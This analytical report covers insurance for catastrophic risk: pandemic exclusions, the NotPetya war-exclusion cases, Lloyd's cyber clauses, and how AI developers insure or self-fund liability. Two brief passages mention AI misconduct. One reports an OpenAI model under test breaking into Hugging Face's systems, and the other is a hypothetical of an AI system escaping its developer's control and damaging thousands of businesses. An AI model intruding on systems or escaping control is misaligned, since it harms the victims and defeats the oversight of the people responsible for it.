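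In July 2021, while the Senate was still looking for a solution to pandemic risk, South (2021) testified for Marsh in *Examining Frameworks to Address Future Pandemic Risk* that ordinary property and liability policies were "severely limited" in how they could respond.

In February 2026, Munich Re (2026) announced that a group of insurers at Lloyd's of London would sell parametric pandemic cover. The announcement cited forecasts of a nearly one-in-three chance of another pandemic on the scale of Covid within ten years, or about 4% a year. At that rate, $1 million of cover would cost an insurer around $40,000 a year in expected claims. If the insurer also had to earn the 8% return on capital assumed earlier, the annual price could reach $120,000. Few restaurants could afford that, and a company that turned down PathogenRX in 2018 might have recognized the danger but found the price too high.

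Parametric cover avoids arguments about physical damage, but it depends on a good trigger. Munich Re had tied an earlier deal to the World Health Organization's six pandemic phases, which the organisation abandoned in 2013. The World Bank's $425 million pandemic bond scheme paid out for Covid in April 2020, but critics said its complicated conditions had delayed the money. A parametric AI policy would need a trusted organisation to decide when a catastrophe had happened, and probably how large it was.

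### Restaurants and AI developers

The virus exclusion left businesses to bear the cost of closing, but governments later took over much of it. If some firms expected this, charity hazard could explain part of the weak demand for PathogenRX, although executives who put off buying it mostly talked about its cost and how rare pandemics were.

Businesses that use AI are in much the same position as the restaurants. If a shop takes all its orders through an AI system and its insurer excludes failures of the underlying model, the shop may not notice the exclusion until the model fails. Thousands of shops with the same gap in their cover would then have a strong case for public help.

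Restaurant owners, like the office owners who lacked terrorism cover, could not have prevented the disaster they faced, but a frontier developer can make one less likely. Insurers' refusal could at most have led restaurants to save more or find other ways to trade. The pandemic is therefore good evidence of who pays for an excluded catastrophe, but much weaker evidence of whether a developer without cover would take more care.

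Unlike the restaurants, victims of an AI catastrophe might also have somebody to sue. If the developer could pay, governments might not need to rescue as many businesses. But the insurers' trade group put the losses from one month of Covid closures at $431 billion for small American businesses alone. Claims that large could easily bankrupt the developer and leave governments to decide whether to pay the rest.

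## War exclusions and cyberattacks

After Covid, American judges mostly held businesses to the wording of their policies, which saved insurers a great deal of money. Courts read policies just as strictly after NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia, but this time it cost insurers money. Insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck because they considered the attack a hostile act by a government, and two New Jersey courts ruled that their war exclusion didn't apply. Insurers have since written new exclusions for attacks by governments, but an AI system could cause similar damage without any government's involvement.

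### Why insurers exclude war

Insurers at Lloyd's of London were excluding war from marine policies by the eighteenth century. War can wreck ships, factories and homes across a region in the same month, and insurers can learn almost nothing about its cost from years of peacetime claims. A New Jersey court explained in 1992 that insurers have no good way to price war because they base premiums on civilian accidents and deaths. The case concerned Agent Orange, a herbicide American forces used in Vietnam, and the court let insurers refuse to pay one of its manufacturers.

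Merck's policies in 2017 used wording that dated from the 1950s. They excluded loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" if a government, its armed forces or its agents were responsible.

### How NotPetya reached Merck

In early 2017 hackers broke into a Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, a program businesses used to send tax data to the government. They hid a back door in the program's updates. On June 27 they used the back door to release NotPetya, which scrambled the files on each computer it reached and displayed a ransom demand.

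Merck ran M.E.Doc on a server in its Ukrainian office. According to the opinion in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2023), the malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually over 40,000. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft.

The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Property Claim Services, a firm that estimates insured losses, put the insurers' share at over $3 billion, roughly 90% of it through silent cover, meaning policies that weren't written for cyberattacks. A tampered update to one country's tax software had caused correlated losses for insurers around the world.

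### What the New Jersey courts decided

Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). It claimed under 26 "all-risk" property policies, which cover damage from any cause they don't exclude. Together the policies provided up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. They also counted corrupted data and software as physical damage, so Merck didn't face the argument that no physical damage had occurred, which insurers later used to defeat American restaurants' claims during Covid.

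The insurers relied on the war exclusion. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that NotPetya was very likely carried out by people acting for Russia. The insurers conceded that the attack might not be "warlike" but argued that it was "hostile", because that word can simply mean unfriendly. On that reading, the exclusion would apply even if a foreign agent broke a shop window out of spite.

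The trial court ruled for Merck on December 6, 2021. The judge noted that insurers had known for years that governments carried out cyberattacks, yet "did nothing to change the language" of the exclusion. The court held that Merck was therefore entitled to assume the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare.

Eight insurers appealed, with about $700 million of cover still in dispute. In May 2023 the appeals court also ruled for Merck. It held that courts must read exclusions narrowly, and that this one required some kind of military action. The judges found that earlier courts had applied similar clauses only where the loss was closely tied to fighting. In one case, a flare from a military aircraft drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it, and the exclusion applied. In another, two cargo ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation, and the court refused to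 treat it as a war loss.

The appeals court didn't decide whether Russia was responsible, because it thought the exclusion wouldn't apply either way. It also didn't say which cyberattacks the exclusion might apply to.

*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by Kennedys, a law firm that often acts for insurers, argues that the trial court was wrong because the judge never defined "traditional" warfare and ignored the word "hostile". The appeals court dealt with "hostile" at length, but its description of the attack as wholly outside any armed conflict is also open to question, since Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. In 2020 American prosecutors had charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over NotPetya and other attacks. A court that examined those facts more closely might have found a military purpose.

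New Jersey's Supreme Court never ruled on the matter. The remaining insurers reached a confidential settlement with Merck in January 2024, days before the court was due to hear the case, according to *Attribution*, an article by the broker Ryan Specialty.

The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with the insurer Zurich. NotPetya disabled about 1,700 of Mondelez's servers and 24,000 of its laptops. Mondelez claimed over $100 million under its property policy, which expressly covered damage from malicious computer code. Zurich refused to pay in 2018, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action, and Mondelez sued in Illinois. The companies settled during the trial in October 2022, so the Illinois court never ruled on the exclusion either.

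Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* puts the settlements at $1.4 billion for Merck and $100 million for Mondelez. Those figures match what the two companies claimed from their insurers, and neither company has published what it received.

### The exclusion Lloyd's required

In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that began or renewed on or after March 31, 2023. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* lists the minimum requirements: policies had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impaired a state's security or its ability to function, and insurers had to explain how they would decide whether a state was responsible.

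Lloyd's later sorted the market's clauses into seven types, which Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, described.

| Type | State-backed attacks it excludes | Position at Lloyd's since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them | Allowed |
| 2 | All attacks in a war, and others that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
| 3 | As Type 2, but it covers losses outside the impaired state if the attack wasn't part of a war | Allowed |
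| 4 | As Type 3, but it also covers wartime attacks outside the warring states | Banned |
| 5 | As Type 2 or 3, but it judges serious harm by whether a state responds with force and how widely infrastructure fails | Allowed |
| 6 | Clauses below the minimum that Lloyd's had temporarily permitted | Banned once the permission expires |
| 7 | No clause, or one below the minimum | Banned |

The most popular model clause in 2023 was LMA5567A, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023). It is a Type 3 clause. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, as it is formally called, excludes three kinds of loss:

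1. Loss that arises from a war, meaning armed conflict with physical force.
2. Loss from a "cyber operation" carried out as part of a war or in immediate preparation for one.
3. Loss from a cyber operation that has a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security, or on its functioning through damage to an essential service such as banking, health care or electricity.

The insurer must prove that a state, or somebody acting under its direction or control, carried out the cyber operation. The insurer and the policyholder must both consider whatever reasonable evidence is available, which may include a statement from the government of the country where the damaged computers are.

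Governments can take a long time to make such a statement. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, more than seven months after the attack. Another model clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2*, explicitly requires the insurer to prove the link from other evidence if the government doesn't name a state. Insurers can also use versions with no attribution wording if they explain to Lloyd's how they would handle attribution.

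LMA5567A might not have let Merck's insurers refuse its claim, even though the clause was written with NotPetya in mind. About a billion dollars would have depended on whether a court decided that NotPetya was part of the fighting in eastern Ukraine. If it did, the clause would have excluded Merck's whole loss. If the court decided that NotPetya was a separate act, the clause would have excluded only the damage to computers in Ukraine, and only if Ukraine had suffered a major detrimental impact. Merck could still have claimed for its computers in the United States and elsewhere.

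### Disputes over the new wording

No court seems to have ruled on the Lloyd's clauses yet. Covington's *Insurance Coverage Strategies for Losses Arising from the Middle East Conflict* (March 2026) still called the Merck decision the leading case, although Covington represented Merck and has a reason to promote the decision.

The March 2026 attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, may test how war exclusions apply to cyberattacks. Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 of the company's systems and demanded no ransom. *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026) calls attribution the central difficulty, and notes that the US government had not formally blamed Iran by March 23. The harm test may be another obstacle, since damage to one company probably didn't have a major detrimental impact on the United States.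 However, LMA5567A sets no minimum harm for an attack carried out as part of a war, and the United States was at war with Iran at the time. An insurer could therefore argue that the clause applied if it could show that Iran directed Handala.

Large companies often buy cover in layers from many insurers. Araullo reports that some companies have five or more different war exclusions in one programme. The same attack could then be covered in the bottom layer, excluded in the next and covered again above that.

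Ordinary espionage and theft by state hackers are easier to classify. In August 2026, American prosecutors named 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in an indictment over intrusions into businesses. Rosanes (2026), in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, judges that cyber policies should probably pay for intrusions like these.

An English ruling in July 2026 further encouraged insurers, though it concerned explosives, not software. Nord Stream AG had claimed €580 million for the 2022 sabotage of its gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea. Claims Journal's *Insurers Avoid $664 Million Hit From Nord Stream Pipeline Blasts* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the war exclusion without deciding who had planted the explosives. She found that the war in Ukraine would have been a significant cause of the sabotage whoever carried it out.

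The Nord Stream policies excluded damage that war caused "directly or indirectly". Mishcon de Reya's *War risks exclusions and indirect causation after Nord Stream* (2026) explains that these words let the insurers win without showing that war was the main cause. LMA5567A uses the same words for losses from a war. But for state cyber operations, it omits them and requires proof that a state was involved, which the Nord Stream insurers didn't have to supply.

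Some insurers have started to sell the excluded cover separately. In July 2026 the Lloyd's insurer Antares backed a policy that covers American power, water and gas companies against state-backed cyberattacks. Recamara (2026) reports in *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators* that total cover is capped for each customer and for all customers together. The overall cap makes the product possible because the insurer knows the most it could lose if one attack hit every customer.

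### Did insurers make firms more secure?

Cyber insurers tightened their terms most sharply between 2020 and 2022, in response to ransomware and before the Lloyd's rule took effect. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that an unexpected surge in claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Insurers also began turning away firms without basic protections like multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

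It is hard to tell how much insurers contributed to the spread of multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that nervous insurers helped make it standard, and many firms probably did install it to keep their cover. But ransomware gangs were frightening firms whether or not they were insured, President Biden ordered federal agencies to adopt it in 2021, and software companies were making it a default setting.

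In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that cyber insurance did little to strengthen security. Insurers rely mainly on questionnaires to assess security, and a firm can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication while leaving it off some old accounts. Most insurers set the price by the firm's revenue and industry, so a hospital that spent $500,000 on better defences might pay the same premium as before.

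Some insurers checked applicants' answers about their security only after a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers found that this protected only the firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. The threat of losing a policy may make other firms answer more carefully, but an inspection before the sale could have revealed the gap before the attack.

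Insurers also learned less from attacks than they could have about which defences work. The lawyers they supply to customers after a breach sometimes prefer not to record which defences failed, because people suing the customer might obtain the report.

One reply is that cyber insurers lacked the tools to do better. For years, American firms had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so insurers had little to learn from. Congress did not pass a law requiring wider reporting until 2022. CSIS points out that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security, but it also credits cyber underwriters with determining what corporate security looked like in practice. Both claims can be true if insurers got firms to buy the same list of products without checking how well the firms used them.

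Insurers were not entirely to blame for the lack of data, though they were partly responsible for not inspecting customers more closely. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, brokers and customers pressed for quick, undemanding checks, and an insurer that insisted on more could lose business to one that didn't. That competitive pressure may be returning. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* (2026) links to a survey in which the industry's biggest worry about cyber was that competition had pushed prices too low.

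Inspection might be more practical for frontier developers. A small business that pays $5,000 a year for cyber cover can't expect its insurer to spend $20,000 testing its network. If annual premiums were 6% to 10% of cover, as Trout expects, a developer with $300 million of catastrophe cover would pay $18 million to $30 million a year, which could fund a serious inspection team. Schwarcz and Wolff are still doubtful, because experts agree much less about how to make AI safe than about how to secure an office network. Even after an excellent inspection, an insurer might not know which safeguards to require.

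Where insurers improved security, they did so by making cover conditional on specific measures. A firm could keep its policy by installing multi-factor authentication, but no improvement in its defences would persuade the insurer to drop the war exclusion. The exclusion leaves the firm with more to lose from a state-backed attack, which in theory gives it a reason to keep better backups. No study seems to have compared firms' security before and after the Lloyd's rule, but the effect is probably small, because firms already need backups to protect against the far more common attacks by criminals.

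### Who pays when the victim is uninsured

A cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, for about five weeks from September 1, 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades major attacks, estimated that the attack cost the economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The trade press reported that the company had been arranging cyber insurance but had not completed the purchase. If so, it lacked cover because it hadn't bought a policy in time, not because of an exclusion.

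In late September the British government announced that it would guarantee a £1.5 billion bank loan to Jaguar Land Rover, mainly to protect the company's suppliers. Taxpayers would lose money only if the company defaulted. Jaguar Land Rover would have to repay the loan, so it still bore its own losses, and the guarantee was much less generous than an insurance payout. But it made borrowing easier in an emergency, and other large employers could reasonably expect similar help.

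Even a well-insured company can bear most of a large cyber loss. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, warned that a cyberattack in April 2025 could reduce its profit by about £300 million. It later received £100 million from its cyber insurers.

The United States has no federal backstop designed for cyberattacks. The terrorism programme can share insurers' losses from a cyberattack that the Treasury certifies, but Recamara notes that GAO has repeatedly called the certification test a poor fit for cyber warfare. If a foreign government shut down a pipeline to cause economic damage, the attack might not meet that test, and insurers would then get no federal help with any claims they owed.

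In March 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on whether to change the programme to handle cyber losses better. Insurers have at times asked for a government backstop for cyber losses, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it is unclear which losses the government would regard as catastrophic, or what it would want from insurers in return. The United States therefore has an insurance exclusion for the worst state-backed attacks but no settled plan for who would pay instead.

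### When no government is behind the attack

In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, with no hostile government behind the intrusion. A clause like LMA5567A excludes only losses from wars and from operations that a state carries out, directs or controls, so it would not exclude the loss from such an intrusion.

Whether a state ordered an attack could make a difference of billions of dollars to an insurer. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and damages the computers of 10,000 businesses, costing each $1 million. The losses would total $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya caused. If a foreign intelligence agency had ordered the attack during a war, the businesses' cyber insurers could refuse to pay. The state-attack exclusion would give them no reason to refuse if the AI system acted by itself, although the losses would be just as large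 and correlated.

Lloyd's knew that its rule was only a rough way to control correlated losses. Turk acknowledged that states aren't the only source of such losses and that many state-backed attacks don't cause them. Lloyd's singled out states because they may be trying to disrupt a whole country. That made sense when few others could cause so much disruption, but it makes less sense if capable AI lets a criminal gang or a faulty agent do similar damage.

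AI could also make attribution harder. If hackers paid by a government rent the same AI agent that ordinary criminals use, the two groups' attacks may look alike. If a state stole a model and then lost control of it, a court would have to decide whether the model was still acting under the state's direction.

Exclusions based on the damage avoid these problems. Infrastructure exclusions in cyber policies can apply no matter who caused the failure. Some policies also have a clause on "widespread events", meaning incidents that hit many unrelated businesses at once. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) shows that insurers can use such a clause to exclude these losses or to cover them up to a limit. In the example of the 10,000 businesses, an insurer with this kind of clause would need to prove only how far the damage had spread.

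AI exclusions don't depend on naming a state either, and they will probably hold up better in court than Merck's war clause did. Merck won partly because its insurers were applying old wording to a new danger, whereas the AI exclusions mention AI explicitly. Courts will enforce a very broad exclusion if its wording is clear. The Merck appeals court cited a 2022 case in which New Jersey's Supreme Court enforced an exclusion for claims "in any way connected with" a company's work in certain New York counties. But insurers would still have to show that AI was involved, and Schwarcz and Wolff warn that a victim may never learn whether an attacker used AI to write the malware.

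If insurers have to pay, they may be able to recover some of the money from the developer. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. The insurers that paid for NotPetya had little hope of collecting from Russia, but an AI developer is a company with assets and no sovereign immunity. It could face lawsuits from hundreds of insurers over a single accident, including many that had never sold it a policy.

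## How frontier developers carry the risk today

Insurers that paid for an AI accident could then sue the developer, which would have little insurance but a lot of cash. In some cases, the insurer's own customer would already have signed away most of the claim.

### Insurance, cash and a $1.5 billion settlement

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to a Reuters summary in Insurance Journal, one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was significantly lower, but all of them agreed that it was far less than the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face.

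OpenAI had also considered insuring itself by setting aside money from its investors, perhaps in a captive insurer. It would otherwise spend that money on chips and staff. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) put the total OpenAI had raised at $60 billion, so OpenAI's policy was worth at most 0.5% of that.

Anthropic has already paid at least part of a large loss itself. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, in instalments, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Two accounts suggest that insurers paid some of this, but their share isn't public. The Financial Times' source said Anthropic was partly using its own funds, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement. CSIS's description of the money as coming from Anthropic's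 balance sheet is therefore probably too simple.

The settlement was more than a tenth of the $13 billion Anthropic had raised that month. Anthropic still released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four days after the judge gave preliminary approval. The case gave developers a good reason to buy books instead of pirating them, but not to train fewer models.

Anthropic has since become much richer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts its funds on hand at $131 billion. The table compares some of Anthropic's finances with OpenAI's reported insurance cover, since Anthropic's limit isn't public. The valuation comes from the newsletter The State of AI.

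| Item | Amount | Multiple of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover, at most | $300 million | 1 |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 5 |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | 56 |
| Smallest societal-scale loss | $50 billion | 167 |
| Anthropic's funds on hand | $131 billion | 437 |
| Anthropic's computing commitments | About $800 billion | 2,667 |
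| Anthropic's valuation, mid-2026 | $965 billion | 3,217 |

The missing cover is small compared with what developers spend on computing. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A $300 million insurance payout would cover about a week's rent.

Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion, so its widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion does not mean it was short of money. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to revalue them as its share value rose.

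Anthropic could therefore pay for a $20 billion accident out of its current funds. It may be less able to in a few years, because it has committed to spending about six times those funds on computing. If it went bankrupt, the suppliers it still owed would compete with the victims for whatever was left. But either side can cancel one of these commitments, the SpaceX deal, on 90 days' notice.

If an insurer offered Anthropic the $20 billion policy priced earlier at $1.62 billion a year, the premium would equal about nine days of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It would also take more than a fifth of the company's operating profit, given the 11% adjusted margin that Mowshowitz reports. A company with $131 billion might sensibly decline the policy and bear the risk itself.

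Trout notes that large firms often buy insurance for the insurer's skill in handling claims, even when they could easily bear the loss. OpenAI may find its policy useful for that reason, even though the policy is small compared with the lawsuits.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, ahead of a planned public share sale. A prospectus must list the main risks to the company's business, and Anthropic's list takes up about 94 pages. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it says exists even "within our organization" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

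Anthropic warns that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). The company also warns that a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly "the insurance industry in the aggregate", has the capacity to cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks insurers may also lack the expertise.

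These warnings don't show that Anthropic asked for catastrophe cover and failed to get it, or that it would have bought a policy at the price on offer. Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to protect the company, because investors who lose money can sue over a danger the prospectus left out. Nearly every sentence in that section describes what "may" or "could" happen.

Still, most prospectuses don't warn that a company's product could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry can pay for. The warning also fits the limits that insurers and brokers describe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic, if anything, played down the danger, because the document mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most cases of AI not following human intentions as ordinary business problems.

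Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. He has long argued that it is better for cautious companies to build powerful AI than to leave the work to careless ones. Someone who accepts that argument despite that risk is unlikely to stop because an insurer won't sell a policy.

The other large developers have published less about insurance. OpenAI has no prospectus, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that the company won't sell shares to the public in 2026. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, began warning investors around 2018 that their AI could expose them to legal claims, but those early warnings concerned flawed or harmful products, not disasters too large to insure.

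SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed its own prospectus in May 2026. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* reports that SpaceX had reserved about $530 million for probable losses in lawsuits, partly over sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok. Such a reserve is a form of self-insurance, but American accounting rules allow it only for losses that are already probable and that the company can estimate, so a company can't reserve money this way for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

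The prospectus also warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes increased SpaceX's legal risk, yet xAI was still offering them. In this case, the risk of having to pay for harm had not been enough to make the company withdraw the modes.

A rich company may lack an insurance policy simply because it didn't want one. Key-person insurance, which pays a company if an executive it depends on dies or can't work, is easy to buy. SpaceX's prospectus calls Elon Musk the "driving force" behind the company's success, but Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that it has no such policy on him.

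### What a captive would add

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and moves $500 million of it into a captive, which then sells the developer a liability policy with a $500 million limit. As with the booking company's captive, the owners still bear the whole loss unless the captive buys reinsurance. If the captive keeps the first $100 million of any loss and reinsures the next $400 million, a premium of 8% of that $400 million comes to $32 million a year. The table leaves out that premium.

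| Arrangement | $500 million accident | $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| No captive | Developer pays $500 million | Developer pays $10 billion, victims lose $10 billion |
| Captive alone | Captive pays $500 million of the developer's money | Developer and captive pay $10 billion, victims lose $10 billion |
| Captive with reinsurance | Captive pays $100 million, reinsurer pays $400 million | Developer and captive pay $10 billion, reinsurer pays $400 million, victims lose $9.6 billion |

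A captive makes reinsurance easier to buy, because reinsurers normally deal with insurers rather than with the companies that want cover. But the reinsurers are the same firms that worry about correlated AI losses, and a developer can't get $20 billion of cover from them just by setting up a captive.

A captive without reinsurance can still help victims, because the developer can't as easily spend the $500 million on chips once it belongs to a regulated insurance company. Some of the money should therefore still be there if the developer runs out of cash. But even the full $500 million would cover only 2.5% of the losses from a $20 billion accident.

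The captive also does little to change how carefully the developer behaves. It creates less moral hazard than ordinary insurance because the owners still pay for accidents. But it has no independent inspectors, and its managers work for the company whose risk they are supposed to price. A developer could nevertheless show customers a genuine certificate for a $500 million policy from its captive. Trout therefore suggests that any law requiring developers to insure should bar pure captives, which cover only their owner.

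### Contracts that leave losses with customers

Developers can also use contracts to reduce what they might owe. A standard agreement with a business customer typically caps the developer's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and usually rules out claims for lost profits.

Suppose the hospital booking company pays a developer $200,000 a year, and a fault in the developer's model causes the $50 million loss of hospital records. The booking company can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. Its own insurer can't recover more than that either, because an insurer that takes over a customer's claim is bound by the limits in the customer's contract with the developer.

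The cap matters most when many customers lose money at once. In the earlier example, a fault in a shared model costs 10,000 businesses $5 million each. If each business pays the developer $100,000 a year, the developer owes its customers no more than $1 billion of their $50 billion loss. The cap reduces what it owes by up to $49 billion, over 160 times what OpenAI's insurance might pay. For a loss like this, the cap weakens the price route far more than any insurance policy could.

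CSIS says the overall effect is to push losses from developers to deployers, and from deployers to consumers. However, a liability cap binds only the people who agreed to it. A patient whose treatment went wrong, or a company attacked by an escaped AI system, can still sue the developer for the full amount if the law allows it. Courts may also refuse to enforce a cap when a developer was grossly negligent. Most people hurt by an engineered disease or a power cut would have no contract with the developer, so a cap would protect it much less in those cases.

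Intellectual property is the main exception to these caps. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service, reproduces a clause in which Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of its models, or the output, infringes someone's rights, and to pay any damages a court awards. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay for other people's losses without limit.

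Developers thus tend to accept unlimited responsibility for copyright claims, one of the AI losses that insurers find easiest to cover, but cap what they owe when a model fails. This is probably because customers feared copyright lawsuits and might not have bought the product without this protection, while few insist on protection from an outage across the whole economy.

Consumers, by contrast, agree to cover Anthropic's losses if they break its rules, according to ConductAtlas' summary of the terms, *User Indemnification of Anthropic Parties*. This could apply to someone who used the model to design a weapon, but few such people could repay even the company's legal costs.

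### Who could insist on insurance

A developer that doesn't need insurance to protect itself might still have to buy it to protect someone else, because several groups have enough power over developers to demand it.

| Who could ask | What they usually want | Does it cover a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| State lawmakers | Safety plans and incident reports | No, SB 53 doesn't require insurance |
| Business customers | Proof of liability and cyber cover | Rarely, because of the exclusions |
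| Data-centre lenders and landlords | Property insurance and guaranteed payments | No, it protects buildings, equipment and loans |
| Company directors | Directors and officers (D&O) insurance | No, it covers claims against the directors |
| Banks that sell the shares | Full disclosure of risks | No |

Business customers have the most regular influence on what insurance developers carry. CSIS calls it "utterly routine" for them to refuse suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant insurance. More than a thousand businesses each spend at least $1 million a year with Anthropic, according to The State of AI. But customers ask for cover against their own losses, such as $20 million of cyber cover in case a bank's data is breached. The bank would gain little from asking for $20 billion of cover against a pandemic, since most of the money would go to other people.

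Worried customers may instead ask for extra protection in their contracts. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its court fight with the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk could lead customers to demand such protection or delay purchases.

Lenders have much larger sums at stake. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company that used about $35 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips, which it leases to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If an accident destroyed Anthropic, the lenders could claim most of their money from Broadcom, so they have little reason to make Anthropic insure against one. Broadcom has more reason to, as does TeraWulf, a data-centre company that has agreed to a 20-year lease in Kentucky, but no demand for catastrophe cover from either company seems to be public.

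Insurers readily cover data centres against property damage. MarketScale, a trade publisher, reports $5 billion in new insurance capacity for data centres, more than 16 times OpenAI's reported liability cover. Insurers can use the price of the chips to work out the most a data centre fire could cost them. Lenders can therefore demand property insurance and get it, but demanding equally large cover for harm the models might cause would probably end the negotiation.

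Directors can refuse to serve without directors and officers (D&O) insurance, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses rising costs for this cover. D&O policies normally exclude claims for injuries and property damage, so the victims of an AI disaster would get nothing from them. But a D&O insurer might ask a board hard questions about safety before renewing, which could have some effect on the developer's conduct.

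The banks that sell a company's shares, called underwriters though they are not insurers, can be liable if its prospectus is misleading, so they want dangers disclosed. An honest statement that the worst losses are uninsurable satisfies them.

Investors can also put pressure on a developer directly. In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to delay its share sale until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Insurance Journal's *NYC Comptroller Levine Urges Anthropic to Pause US IPO* (2026). A large investor could also ask a developer to buy catastrophe cover, but it would have to name an amount that someone was willing to sell.

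### Have developers held anything back?

Developers have often delayed or restricted models, or put off training them, and governments have sometimes restricted models too. Insurance does not seem to have been the reason in any public case.

| Year | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages | Fear of misuse |
| 2023 | Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the European Union | A privacy regulator's questions |
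| 2024 | Meta kept a model that handles images out of the European Union | Uncertainty about European rules |
| 2025 | OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download | More safety tests |
| 2026 | The US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export controls |
| 2026 | Anthropic delayed training its next model | Concern about the pace of AI |

The latest delay is the most relevant because it affected training, not just release. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the training while asking for mandatory checks on AI. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did too. The delay is evidence against that conclusion, though Anthropic would lose little from a short one.

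EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it may delay, restrict or decide against a release if evaluations or monitoring show that more testing is needed. It warns investors that this could damage its competitive position. By these accounts, Anthropic might hold back a model because of test results, but it treats a lack of insurance as another risk for shareholders to accept.

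The lack of known cases isn't conclusive. Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a product, and a lawyer's worry about uninsured claims could contribute to a delay that the company attributes to safety. Developers have also never had billions of dollars of cover, so nobody can compare their conduct before and after losing it.

But developers would have a good reason to complain publicly if a lack of insurance were holding them back. The reactor builders of the 1950s and the vaccine makers of 1976 told Congress they couldn't proceed without cover, and Congress protected them. A frontier developer that wanted similar protection could point to a model it hadn't released because nobody would insure it, but none seems to have done so.

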